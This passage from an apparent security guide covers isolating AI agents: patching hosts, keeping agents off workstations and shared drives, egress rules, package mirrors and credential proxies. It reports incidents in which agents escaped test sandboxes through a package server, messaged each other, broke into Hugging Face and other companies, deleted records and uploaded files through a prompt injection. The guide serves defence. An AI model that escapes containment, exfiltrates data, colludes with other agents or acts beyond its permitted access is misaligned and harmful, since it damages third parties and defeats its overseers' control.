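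Updates can also cause outages without any attacker. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. A company could similarly crash its agent hosts by installing a kernel fix on all of them at once after testing only that a machine boots with it.

The right pace depends on what a layer protects and how easily someone could poison its updates:

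- Host kernel, VMM and VMM libraries. Install these within about three days of the distribution's fix, after a few hours of real jobs on one host. They keep the agent in, and their packages come signed from a distribution, so a longer hold gains little.
- Container runtime and proxies. These deserve the same speed because they handle input from the agent, and they need only a restart.
- Security fixes for agent software. Install these within a day or so, and sooner if strangers can reach the gateway.
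- Routine agent releases, plugins and code libraries. Hold these for a few days and pin the exact version. Registries let many people publish, and the code often runs as soon as it is installed.
- Firmware and microcode. A normal maintenance window is usually soon enough, because processor leaks are slow to exploit and a failed firmware update can leave a machine unable to start. Hosts shared by different owners need fixes for leaks between guests much sooner.

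### Flaws without a fix

Even perfect patching leaves a host open to flaws that no defender knows about, such as Januscape, which remained unknown to defenders for almost 16 years. The 3% in the table counts only known flaws. Nobody can calculate the equivalent figure for unknown flaws, but it could well be 100%.

Patching makes an attack harder. Trail of Bits' agent tried Januscape within an hour, but after the updates it had to search the source code and combine four flaws, three of them new, in a run that lasted about 12 hours. A longer attack gives the owner more chances to notice it, and the many crashes during this one would be hard to miss on a monitored host. A better model might need much less time.

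Trail of Bits also recommends limiting how long an agent can run and giving it a clean environment for each use. Operators can do both without knowing which flaw the agent might find. A four-hour limit would interrupt a 12-hour search if the agent cannot save its notes and continue in the next session.

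## Keeping agents off workstations and shared drives

Time limits give little protection when an agent runs on someone's everyday computer. A hijacked agent can read the files worth stealing in seconds, because they are in well-known places, so it doesn't need to spend 12 hours hunting for a flaw. For most companies, moving agents off workstations and shared drives will probably prevent more damage than any change to the hypervisor.

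### What a workstation gives an agent

A workstation builds up access for years, since its owner keeps logging in to new services and rarely removes an old key. An agent that runs under the owner's account gets all of it on the first day:

- Browser sessions. After a login, a website leaves a token in the browser so that the user doesn't have to log in again. Anyone who copies the token can usually get in without a password or a code from the user's phone. An agent that works in the user's own browser doesn't even have to copy it. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* warns that Claude, when opened in Chrome's side panel, can see the current page even if it is behind a login.
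- Key files. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists server login keys, cloud credentials and the tokens that developers keep in project folders. Programs also often inherit secrets from the session that started them, whether or not they need them.
- Password stores. OpenClaw has a plugin for the password manager 1Password. As McKerchar, in *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security*, points out, an attacker could simply email the agent and ask for the contents. McKerchar, who runs security at Sophos, adds that anyone who can message the agent effectively has its permissions, despite multi-factor authentication.
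- VPN access. An open session lets the agent contact internal services that outsiders cannot reach.
- Synchronised folders. A program such as OneDrive or Dropbox copies each change to the cloud and to the owner's other devices, and often to colleagues. If the agent damages a file, the program spreads the damage.

In Anthropic's phishing exercise, Claude sent out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs, which shows how easily an attacker can collect such credentials. All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the result doesn't show how often such attacks work in general. Better training may not help much, since Anthropic thinks a human contractor given the same script would also have sent the credentials.

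Anthropic concludes that only the environment can stop this kind of attack, by blocking the outgoing request or by keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach. Keeping the file out of reach is more dependable, because the agent can still send data to a destination the network rules allow. NVIDIA's security testers, however, call network restrictions mandatory but only recommend blocking reads outside the project folder. Both should be mandatory on a machine that holds many credentials.

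After the exercise, the team posted the working prompt in Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's own agents read Slack. The team then added a marker string to the thread so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Moving the work to another machine

Microsoft published its guidance on OpenClaw the same month. OpenClaw can install code from strangers and act with its user's credentials, so Microsoft describes it as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials" and advises against running it on any standard workstation, personal or corporate. A company that wants to evaluate it should use a dedicated virtual machine or a separate computer that nobody uses for daily work. The agent should have its own unprivileged accounts and access only to non-sensitive data. The company should expect to reinstall the machine regularly.

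Giving the agent separate accounts matters as much as giving it a separate machine. In Microsoft's example attack, someone installs a malicious plugin from OpenClaw's public registry. The attacker obtains the agent's tokens and uses them through ordinary online interfaces, where the activity looks like normal automation. Moving OpenClaw to a spare PC achieves very little if those tokens belong to the employee's main account.

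This advice suits a trial better than daily use, because most office work involves some sensitive data. Microsoft suggests that most organisations may be better off not deploying OpenClaw at all. McKerchar doubts that even experienced companies can make it both safe and useful.

NVIDIA's Secure Agent Workspace is for companies that want agents to handle sensitive data every day. Each employee gets a managed virtual machine, either on the company's own servers or on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The employee logs in through the company's single sign-on and directs the agent from a browser, terminal or code editor. The agent's commands run in the virtual machine and the laptop only displays the work, so a hijacked agent doesn't find the employee's browser profile or home directory.

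NVIDIA builds the workspace in two phases. The first controls who can enter the virtual machine and which services it can contact. This phase also requires a person to approve any change to another system, such as merging code or updating a support ticket. The second adds a sandbox inside the virtual machine that checks each action against a signed policy, and a proxy that keeps the real passwords and keys away from the agent. A company that stops after the first phase could still leave keys where the agent can read them, so it makes sense to install the proxy at the start.

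Approval is a weak control if people have to give it often, as Claude Code's 93% approval rate suggests. NVIDIA's version should work better because employees approve only changes to other systems, not every command.

A permanent virtual machine for each employee can also end up like a second workstation. NVIDIA's security testers warn that long-running sandboxes collect cached credentials, downloaded code and material from earlier projects. They recommend creating a new sandbox for each task or rebuilding the existing one on a schedule, such as weekly. Anyone who works for several clients should have a new sandbox for each task, because a malicious document from one client could otherwise expose another client's files.

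Remote desktop programs can also undo the separation. They often offer to share the laptop's clipboard and drives with the remote machine, and an employee who accepts gives the agent access to the laptop's files again. Administrators should turn this sharing off for everyone.

### What happens in a shared folder

People who move an agent into a virtual machine often share a folder with it so that they can see its work. Suppose an employee shares a folder called Reports from a laptop:

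1. A program on the laptop makes Reports appear as a directory inside the virtual machine. This is a mount. It gives the guest access to the original files without copying them.
2. The agent opens a budget. The guest sends a request to the program, which reads the real file with the employee's permissions.
3. The agent saves a change, and the program writes it to the same file. Without a backup, the old version is gone.
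4. The agent deletes some old drafts, and the program deletes them from the laptop.
5. The next day, the employee opens a spreadsheet that the agent made. The laptop now has to process a file that came from the virtual machine.

Harmful files can cross a virtual machine's boundary through a mount even when the hypervisor works correctly, because a mount exists to carry files across. A file that someone opens later can do more harm than a deleted one. A spreadsheet can contain macros, and a code project can contain settings that start a program when a developer opens it. NVIDIA's testers cite a malicious settings file in a shared code repository, which can affect everyone who downloads the project. They want agents to be unable to change such files, even with the user's approval.

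Anthropic offers three kinds of mount in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work:

| Mount | What it prevents | What a hijacked agent can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read-only | Changes, deletions and new files | Read everything, and send it wherever the network rules allow |
| Read-write, no delete | Deletions | Read everything, overwrite files with rubbish and add malicious ones |
| Read-write | Nothing inside the folder | Read, change, add and delete anything |

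A no-delete mount helps prevent an agent from deleting too much during a clean-up, but an attacker can still ruin a file without deleting it. It is safer to mount the source files read-only and give the agent a separate, empty folder for its results. The agent could still leak anything it can read, so the source folder should hold only what the task requires.

A mount can also expose more than the chosen folder if it contains symbolic links, small files that point to another location. Suppose Reports contains a link called `archive` that points to the employee's login keys. A program that checks only the written path will allow access because that path is inside Reports. Anthropic therefore advises developers to follow the link first and check where it ends. Prasakis's comparison of Mac sandboxes, the study that introduced SideKernel, tested whether a link to a file inside the folder worked,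 and every sandbox that ran passed. It did not test whether the sandboxes blocked links to locations outside the folder.

CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-44470* describes a related mistake in Claude Desktop for Windows. A service with full system privileges did not check whether one of its folders was a link to another location, so an ordinary user of the computer could make it create a file anywhere. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.3834.0. The attacker already had to be on the computer, so the flaw was not a way out of the virtual machine.

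### Network drives and sync clients

Sharing a network drive with an agent is riskier than sharing a local folder because many people rely on the same files. The agent also gets whatever access its user has, which on an old team drive is often far more than the user remembers. According to Anthropic's *Desktop and filesystem access*, which covers an edition of Claude Desktop for companies, the agent can read and write every file the user's account can reach in an attached folder.

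On Windows, that edition lets only the user attach a network drive, and commands in the virtual machine cannot reach it. Claude's file tools run outside the virtual machine and can still read, search and change files on the drive, so a hijacked agent can tamper with a script there even though it cannot run it.

On a Mac, the software treats network drives as local folders, so the restriction on commands probably doesn't apply. Anthropic's sample configuration lets users attach `/Volumes/Shared/Projects`, which looks like a shared drive. Administrators who copy the sample should remove that entry. If they omit the list of allowed folders, users can attach any folder they can open. An empty list blocks every folder but still lets the agent create files in its own scratch space.

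Sync clients cause the same problem less visibly, because a synced folder looks local. An administrator may give the agent access to `Documents` and forget that the company's sync client copies it to a shared site. The client also copies files from the shared site, so an outsider who can add a file there can put hidden instructions in a folder the agent reads. The agent's folder should therefore be outside every synced location.

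### Claude Cowork

Cowork is a useful case because Anthropic has explained its design in detail and has since changed much of it. Most Cowork users are not programmers, and Anthropic decided they should not have to judge whether a command is safe. In the first version, the whole agent ran in a virtual machine on the user's computer. According to Anthropic, only the user's chosen folder and a settings folder were visible from inside it. The user's credentials stayed in the computer's password store, and the virtual machine received a limited token for each session.

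Anthropic later moved two parts of Cowork out of the virtual machine. Cowork stopped working completely if the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the harness onto the computer itself, where Claude could still help the user fix the problem. It also moved out local MCP servers, the small programs that connect an agent to other software. They were hard to audit inside the virtual machine, they broke when it was updated, and some needed programs on the computer, such as databases.

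Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal because the code Claude writes still runs in the virtual machine. That reasoning holds for shell commands, but Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* lists file reads and writes, web fetches and local MCP servers among the operations that, in local sessions, now run directly on the device under the app's own permission checks. NVIDIA's testers recommend putting all of an agent's tools in the sandbox, because attackers can use those left outside to bypass it.

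The first version also had no component that could grant an exception. Anthropic's *Security and data handling* describes an edition for US government agencies that does allow exceptions. That edition's file tools ask the user before they read or write outside the attached folders, so a user who clicks "allow" without reading the request can extend the agent's access. A request to open a named file is easier to judge than a shell command, though. NVIDIA has the stronger case on MCP servers, since they run with the same permissions as any other program the user starts, but administrators can turn them off.

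A larger problem emerged in July. The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026) reports that researchers at Accomplish AI got Cowork's agent to read and write files all over a Mac, not just in the folder they had shared. Cowork had mounted the Mac's entire disk in the virtual machine, with write access, and relied on the guest's kernel to hide it from everyone except the guest's administrator. A recently disclosed flaw in that kernel let the agent become administrator. By Accomplish AI's count, this affected about 500,000 people who ran Cowork locally on Macs.

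This contradicts Anthropic's written statement in May that nothing else on the host was visible. The rest of the host was visible to any program with enough rights in the guest, and a guest on an agent host should never depend on withholding those rights. Updating the guest's kernel would have stopped this attack, but not a later one that used another kernel flaw. Sharing only the connected folders would have stopped both. Mounting the whole disk read-only would have prevented changes, but the agent could still have read everything.

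According to The Hacker News, Anthropic closed the report without issuing a fix, and people who chose to run Cowork locally remained exposed. The change to cloud sessions removed the problem for most users. Cloud sessions became the default on 7 July, according to Android Authority's *Claude Cowork lands on web and mobile* (2026). Since 6 October, new tasks on individual plans can run only in the cloud, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*. Existing desktop deployments at companies can still run locally.

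The security of a local virtual machine also depends on the computer it runs on. NVD's *CVE-2026-7574 Detail* describes how some versions of Cowork on the Mac started their virtual machine without checking that its disk image was genuine. Malware already running under the user's account could alter the image and then run inside the virtual machine every time the machine started. This would give the malware access to few new files, but it could hide from the company's security software, which cannot inspect the virtual machine.

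In a cloud session, Claude's code runs in a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers. When it needs a file from the user's computer, the desktop app sends a copy of only that file, and only from a connected folder. This is much better than mounting a disk. The drawback is that the file's contents leave the computer, which some companies won't accept. Claude can still write to the connected folders through the app and use any email account or website the user has connected. Anthropic says that isolation "doesn't limit what Claude reads or does". It advises users to create a dedicated folder for Claude and keep backups.

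### A replacement for the shared drive

The safest way to give an agent files from a shared drive is to copy only the files it needs, let it work on the copies, inspect the results and release them through a step the agent cannot control.

Suppose a purchasing officer wants an agent to compare five suppliers' bids and write a two-page memo. The bids are on a team drive with thousands of other files, including contracts and salary data. One bid contains hidden instructions for any AI system to rank that supplier first and collect the other suppliers' prices.

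1. Copy in. The officer selects the five bids and the scoring sheet. A transfer program on a separate, trusted machine copies those six files to a new virtual machine as a read-only disk. It refuses symbolic links. It also makes real copies, because a hard link, which some systems use to save space, is a second name for the original file.
2. Work. The agent reads the bids and writes to an empty output folder. The virtual machine has no connection to the team drive and no keys to it, and its network rules allow only the traffic that the model needs.
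3. Collect. When the agent finishes, the virtual machine shuts down. The transfer program takes only what the officer expected, in this case one text file below a size limit. It rejects everything else, including scripts, settings files and documents with macros.
4. Inspect. The officer reads the memo as plain text and checks the scores against the original bids.
5. Release. The transfer program saves the approved memo on the drive under a new name. It can add files to one folder and cannot replace existing ones.
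6. Delete. The company deletes the virtual machine, along with the copied bids.

The agent may still follow the hidden text and praise the wrong supplier, so the officer has to check the scores as well as the grammar. The agent could also try to put the rival prices in the memo, but that would do little damage because the officer already has them. The salary data is safe because it was never on the machine.

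The transfer program fetches files from the agent's machine and copies them to the shared drive, never the reverse. The agent's machine has no login for the drive. If the agent could start the transfer or choose where the files went, an attacker who controlled the agent could do the same.

A company should keep the transfer program small because it is custom software, like the proxy that failed at Anthropic, and it reads files that a hijacked agent may have written. For code, most companies can use their existing review process. The agent can submit its changes as a patch, as Tracekit Box does, and a developer can review the patch before it reaches the main project.

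### Whether separation makes agents less useful

This copying takes time, and some people will skip it. A developer who runs an agent directly on a laptop has every tool and login ready, and can watch the files change. If the company's safe option is much slower, employees may go back to running agents on their laptops without telling anyone. McKerchar warns that refusing new tools without offering alternatives frustrates people and leads them to break rules.

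Of the 68 coding agent users in Prasakis's survey, 35 had never run agents in a sandbox and seven had stopped doing so. Six of those seven said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort. Among the 33 current and former sandbox users, eight complained about having to set everything up from scratch, eight about networking, and seven about file sharing being hard or slow.

But only four of the 35 people who had never used a sandbox had looked into it and found it too difficult, so inconvenience doesn't explain most of the gap. Twenty-one had never considered one, and 11 didn't know of a good option. A company could therefore get many people to use a sandbox by installing one for them. A third of the agent users worked in cyber security, so Prasakis expects sandbox use to be lower among developers in general.

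Prasakis built SideKernel to make a sandbox feel almost like the developer's own Mac. One command starts a microVM with the current folder mounted and Claude Code installed. The user's Claude login stays outside the microVM, in a proxy. If the agent needs another file, it can request that file alone, and the user approves or refuses in a window on the Mac.

That single-file request is a good idea, and other sandboxes should copy it. The automatic mount is more doubtful, because the agent can read, change or destroy anything in the folder. Prasakis accepts this risk because Claude Code would have the same access without a sandbox. This is reasonable for one developer with a backed-up project, but much less so for someone who starts SideKernel in a home directory or on a team drive.

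SideKernel passed 19 of 23 tests of convenience features, the same number as Docker Sandboxes, while three other products passed 12 each. Prasakis both built SideKernel and scored it. Two of the points were for passing text and images through the clipboard, which a cautious administrator would turn off. The score shows that a microVM can be pleasant to use, but the tests didn't measure security, and nobody has formally reviewed SideKernel's security.

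Separation can also make an agent more useful, because its owner can leave it to work alone. When Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox that blocked network access by default and limited changes to the project folder, permission prompts fell by 84%. An hour of uninterrupted work can easily make up for the minutes spent copying files.

SideKernel runs Linux, so it cannot test native Mac applications. A developer who needs to test one should use a spare Mac without personal accounts. Website logins are easier to separate. An agent that prepares expense claims can work in a browser on its own machine, using its own account that can only create drafts. The employee can then check the drafts and submit them from their laptop.

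## Separating agent hosts from the corporate network

An agent with its own machine and account can still reach many of the company's systems if that machine is on the office network. File servers, internal websites and build systems often accept connections from any machine on that network, and some of them can also reach the internet. A company therefore has to decide which systems the agent host may contact, and then check what those systems can contact.

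### Drawing the network as a graph

An administrator can draw a network as a graph, with a node for each system and an arrow from one system to another if the first can open a connection to the second. If a chain of arrows leads from the agent host to the internet, the host can reach the internet through the systems in between. A firewall rule usually removes one arrow, which blocks that access only if no other chain remains.

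An arrow doesn't guarantee that the agent can get through, because the system in the middle has to pass something on, either by design or because of a flaw. It is safer to assume that an agent can turn any system it can contact into a relay. This overstates the risk from well-built services, but a company rarely knows in advance which ones those are.

Suppose a company runs a coding agent that needs only its model and some software packages, and a firewall blocks the agent host from contacting the internet. The network has six nodes: the agent host, a model proxy, a package mirror, a file server, an employee's workstation and the internet. These connections are open:

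- The agent host can contact the model proxy, the mirror, the file server and the workstation.
- The model proxy can contact the internet, where the model runs.
- The mirror can contact the internet to fetch packages, and the file server to store backups.
- The workstation can contact the internet and the file server.
- The file server can contact the internet to synchronise with cloud storage.

Six routes still lead from the agent host to the internet. The administrator can remove links one at a time and find another way to do what each link was used for.

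| Link removed | How the work continues | Routes to the internet | Can the agent host reach the file server? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 6 | Yes, directly |
| Agent host to file server | The workstation copies files to and from the agent host | 5 | Yes, through the mirror or the workstation |
| Agent host to workstation | The workstation opens every connection between the two | 3 | Yes, through the mirror |
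| Mirror to file server | The file server collects the backups itself | 2 | No |
| Mirror to internet | The workstation downloads approved packages and sends them to the mirror | 1 | No |

The last two links don't involve the agent host, so an administrator who reviewed only its firewall rules would miss them. Some of the replacements add arrows, but these point towards the agent's side. A hijacked agent can still put a malicious file where the workstation will collect it, but it can't open a connection to the workstation.

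The remaining route runs through the model proxy. The agent needs this route to work, so the administrator cannot close it but can restrict the proxy to a single provider.

### The way out at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out through a package server much like the mirror in this example. OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, with the usual safeguards off. The agents had no direct internet access. To let them install software, OpenAI gave them access to Artifactory, a package server made by the company JFrog, which OpenAI ran on its own network. OpenAI's technical report dates the main events:

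| Date in July | Boundary | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | Test environment to internet | Agents reached a public web page through the package server |
| 8 | One agent to another | Agents began leaving each other messages on the package server |
| 9 | Sandbox to virtual machine | Two agents, hours apart, gained root in the virtual machine around their sandbox |
| 9 | Virtual machine to internet | OpenAI's network controls refused a direct connection, and the agent went through the package server instead |
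| 9 | Internet to another company | Agents ran code in a customer's application on Modal, a cloud provider |
| 11 | Internet to Hugging Face | Agents ran commands on production servers at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets |
| 12 | Hugging Face's private network | Agents connected the machine on Modal to Hugging Face's VPN |
| 13 | Hugging Face's source code | Agents downloaded private code over that VPN |

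The block on direct connections worked. An agent with root could have switched off a firewall inside its virtual machine, but OpenAI enforced the block elsewhere on the network.

The package server failed as a boundary. Agents had taken it over in an earlier test, and OpenAI brought a rebuilt version online on 6 July. OpenAI had blocked the vulnerable functions, removed a login that many jobs shared, and limited the kinds of request agents could make. Within two days, agents were reaching the internet through the server again, using a previously unknown flaw that had no patch. Removing the server's own internet connection would have closed this route without anyone having to find the flaw first.

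The server also connected agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the server, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents discovered the others because the server's cache showed which packages other users had fetched. A read-only shared server might therefore still fail to keep agents apart if it fetches packages on request and lets every user see which ones it has fetched.

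Agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face production servers, gained root on at least one machine, and went from a single server to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. They also took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

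The customer application on Modal became a relay in the same way as the package server. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) linked it to CyberGym, the project behind the benchmark. The application required no login, and the agents gained root inside the customer's container, though Modal's own isolation held. Hugging Face's defences had relied on its VPN as a boundary around its source code. Once the agents had a stolen VPN key, a machine at another company was inside that boundary, through a connection no administrator had set up.

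OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Either way, many of them had tasks they couldn't complete. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Earlier, in May, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on Google Drive files. It had no internet access, so it tried to reach the internet through the package server.

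A company can accidentally create the same pressure by blocking something the job requires. It should still restrict the network, but someone should try the task under those restrictions before giving it to an agent, and the agent should have an easy way to report that it is stuck.

### OpenAI's network changes

On 20 July, the day after agents had gone further into OpenAI's systems, the company cut most outgoing traffic from the research environment and deleted private links to its web cache, a service that fetched web pages for some jobs. It required a microVM for every job and initially denied all outgoing connections. It also blocked the agents' access to Artifactory and later removed Artifactory from the environment.

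OpenAI concluded that removing direct internet access is not enough when jobs can reach shared services, cloud systems or private links that offer "transitive paths" out. Under its longer-term plan, high-risk jobs are no longer allowed direct or transitive internet access, except through a cached service for work that needs it. Separate layers at the sandbox and across the wider cluster enforce these limits. Further controls are meant to stop a job, or a service it has taken over, from changing its own network rules.

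These changes are sensible, but the cached service may still let agents publish to the web. In May, agents used the older web cache, which OpenAI provided for access to web content, to create a repository on Hugging Face. A replacement that can fetch live pages needs testing for the same problem.

### Anthropic's open connection

Anthropic's models also reached outside companies during security tests, but they had no boundary to break. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) says that OpenAI's models exploited a new flaw to get out, while Claude used "an open path". Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the setup, and neither knew that the machines had live internet access.

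After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. The model's behaviour was most alarming in the one where Mythos 5 published a malicious Python package, but another did more damage. In that incident, the invented target company had the same name as a real website, and in four runs Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. According to Anthropic's later assessment, it also deleted records. In the third incident, a research model that couldn't reach its intended target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one of them. These attacks needed only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

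In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that its first search had missed. The incident involved another test built by the same partner. Anthropic then searched much more widely and found nothing else as serious. In July, it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it put more of the blame on the models, but still believed that none would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended.

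According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. When it checked recent tests inside its own sandbox software, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to outside systems. It found several misconfigurations that models had used, though without compromising anything outside. A company with ordinary agents should probably expect the same pattern, with agents using misconfigurations far more often than they break through the sandbox boundary.

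An open door is cheap to find by testing. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm before every evaluation that the sandbox has no internet access by default, and that it can reach only the model. A company can automate this with a short script that runs on the agent host before each job. The script should try to:

- open a connection to an outside address, both directly and through each proxy;
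- look up an outside name;
- contact a machine on the corporate network;
- contact another agent's machine.

The job should start only if all of these fail. The script can find a forgotten connection like the one at Irregular, but not an unknown flaw in a package server.

Anthropic also recommends wording limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). If such a claim is false, the model has a reason to think real systems are part of the exercise. Instructions don't enforce anything, but wording them correctly takes no extra effort. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, described by OpenAI, the agents had internet access by design, but nobody had told them how they could use it.

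### Rules for the agent's network

Agent hosts should have their own network segment, separated from everything else by a firewall. In a cloud, a separate account is even better, because an agent that gained enough permissions in a shared account could change its own firewall rules. CrowdStrike puts all its agent harnesses on segmented networks and runs riskier work in separate cloud accounts with their own restricted identities and logs.

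Egress control, the set of rules on where a machine may connect, should deny everything by default. A list of forbidden sites will always be incomplete, while a list of permitted ones can be short. For the coding agent in the example, the rules could look like this:

| From | To | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent host | Model proxy | Allow |
| Agent host | Its own package mirror | Allow downloads only |
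| Agent host | Other agents' machines | Deny |
| Agent host | Internal and metadata addresses | Deny, whatever other rules permit |
| Agent host | Anything else | Deny and log |
| Package mirror | Anything | Deny |
| Model proxy | The model provider | Allow, with the company's own key |
| Model proxy | Anything else | Deny and log |

The separate rule for internal addresses protects against mistakes in other rules. An administrator may permit a website by name, and whoever controls that name can point it at an address inside the company. The proxy in Tracekit Box, the microVM tool by Ghosh, therefore looks up each name itself and refuses private addresses even if the name is on the allowed list. It then connects to the address it checked, so pointing the name at a different address after the check has no effect on that connection.

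A cloud machine can request information about itself from a metadata address, usually `169.254.169.254`, and the response often includes temporary credentials for the company's cloud account. The agents at Hugging Face collected credentials this way. Both CrowdStrike and Ghosh block these addresses at their proxies. Without the block, a proxy that fetches whatever the agent requests might return its own credentials. It is also wise to give the agent's machine no cloud permissions, so that the metadata service has no useful credentials to return.

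Ghosh notes a gap in Tracekit Box's address check. On many cloud machines, the provider translates the public address outside the machine, so the host doesn't recognise it as its own. If the agent is allowed to contact that address, it could reach services on its own host. The operator has to block that address by hand.

### A package mirror for each agent

Each agent should have its own package mirror, or at least share one only with agents that could safely share a host. The mirror should hold ordinary files, accept no uploads and have no outgoing connections. A separate program can download approved packages, scan them and copy them in. When the job ends, the company should delete the mirror along with the virtual machine.

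An offline package source can be as simple as a read-only disk with the packages that the project normally uses. If an agent needs a package that isn't there, someone has to approve it, and the job may have to wait. This should be rare for a bug fix in an existing application, because the project already lists its packages. It would happen constantly for an agent that experiments with new software, so the company may prefer a mirror that fetches packages on request. An agent could use that mirror to send data out of the isolated network, so it shouldn't hold anything secret.

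Public package services can also relay data. Tracekit Box has a preset that allows access to the standard download service for the Go programming language. Ghosh warns that this service fetches modules from whatever address the caller names, so an agent could use it to send project data to a site of its choice.

### Two enforcement points outside the guest

At least two separate mechanisms should enforce the network rules, such as a proxy on the host and a firewall at the edge of the segment. Neither should run inside the guest, because an agent that gains root there can change anything in it.

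Suppose a firewall is accidentally left open in one deployment out of 50. If a second firewall fails just as often but independently, both will be open in only one deployment out of 2,500. But if the same template configures both, one mistake in it can open both, and the rate may be as high as one in 50. These rates are invented, but they show why the two firewalls should have different software, different configuration files and, ideally, different administrators.

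Two independent firewalls would very likely have prevented Anthropic's incidents. They would not have stopped OpenAI's agents if both had allowed access to the package server and neither had restricted the server's own traffic. Adding layers does not help when every layer makes the same exception. The administrator has to list those exceptions and check what agents can reach through each one.

### What an allowed domain permits

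Most allowlists consist of domain names, and an administrator usually adds a domain for a single purpose. But the agent can then use everything the domain offers, with any account it can get. An agent allowed to download a library from a code-hosting site may also be able to publish files there to a stranger's account. Allowing a cloud storage service's domain can let the agent reach storage that belongs to thousands of other customers.

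Claude Cowork had this problem with Anthropic's own domain. Cowork has to contact `api.anthropic.com` to reach the model, so its proxy allowed that address. Someone outside Anthropic reported an attack in which a file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to that account through the file storage feature at the same address. The proxy allowed the upload because the address was permitted.

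Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry is a "capability grant", because it opens every function available at that domain. It added a second proxy that reads the traffic to its API and accepts only requests with the session token issued to that virtual machine, so the attacker's key no longer works. The proxy also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere, which could have turned the API into a relay.

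Anthropic put this proxy inside the virtual machine. It says its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's, while the source can be identified inside the virtual machine. That is a good reason not to rely on the server alone. But a proxy on the user's computer, just outside the guest, could also identify the source if each guest had its own channel to the proxy, as in Ghosh's design. The outside position is safer, because an agent that gained administrator access to the guest, as one did in Accomplish AI's attack on Cowork in July, could probably disable a proxy inside.

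To restrict what an agent does at a domain, the proxy has to read encrypted traffic. It presents its own certificate to the agent's programs, decrypts the request, and opens a separate encrypted connection to the site. Some programs reject this certificate, so Tracekit Box normally reads encrypted traffic only to sites for which it holds a key. For other sites, it can read the site's name and port but not the contents. An operator can set it to read all traffic, but this breaks some programs.

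Even a proxy that inspects all traffic can't reliably recognise stolen data, since an agent can rephrase or encode it. The rules should therefore cover things the proxy can check, such as which account a request uses, whether it reads or writes, and how much data it sends. For many agents, the simplest approach is to allow downloads from a few sites and have a person or a separate program do any publishing.

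### Credentials added by a proxy

An agent often needs to use a key but doesn't need to see it. In Tracekit Box, the guest receives a random placeholder string instead of the key, so an attacker who steals the string gets nothing usable. When the agent sends a request containing the placeholder, the proxy on the host replaces it with the real key, but only for the exact sites the operator listed and only in the part of the request where a key belongs. The proxy blocks the placeholder elsewhere in traffic it can read, and removes the real key if a site repeats it in a reply.

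CrowdStrike's proxy also adds credentials to the agent's requests. The company's test environments contain no live secrets. When a test needs credentials, CrowdStrike uses either test-only credentials or canaries, which are decoys whose use can be detected, and it can revoke both kinds immediately. Anthropic could likewise cancel the limited token in a Cowork virtual machine without affecting the user's own login.

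A credential proxy prevents a hijacked agent from stealing a key but not from misusing it. If the key permits deleting a repository, the agent can send a deletion request through the proxy, which will add the key. The operator still has to choose a key with narrow permissions or configure the proxy to block such requests. With a proxy, the attacker loses access when the agent stops, whereas a stolen key can work for months from anywhere.

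The proxy also becomes a target, since it holds the real keys and reads input from the agent. Ghosh found and fixed nine problems in Tracekit Box, one of which could have let a crafted request send a real key to the wrong site while only the approved site appeared in the log. All 13 of the tool's end-to-end checks passed, including one that tried to send a placeholder in the wrong place. But these were scripted attacks, and nobody has yet published a test in which a capable agent tries to escape Tracekit Box.

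### A separate identity domain

Network separation does little if the same logins work on both sides. If the agent's accounts share an identity domain with corporate accounts, meaning that one directory manages both, an attacker who takes over the agent's accounts can try them on every system that trusts that directory. An administrator who signs in to the agent host with a corporate account may also leave credentials there that work elsewhere.

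Agents should have accounts in a separate directory that the corporate systems don't trust. The agents' environment can safely trust the corporate directory, so that employees can sign in through the company's single sign-on. That environment then depends on the corporate directory, which should be the better protected of the two. The sign-in should give the agent host only a short-lived token that no other system accepts.

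Separating agent hosts from the corporate network adds work. Someone has to maintain a second directory, and an agent that files support tickets needs its own account in the ticket system. But setting up each account makes the company decide what the agent may do in that system.

A separate directory would not have protected Hugging Face, because the agents stole a key that its VPN accepted. A company can reduce this risk by having the VPN check for a registered company device as well as a valid key, and by limiting each key to a few internal services.

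### CrowdStrike's seven layers

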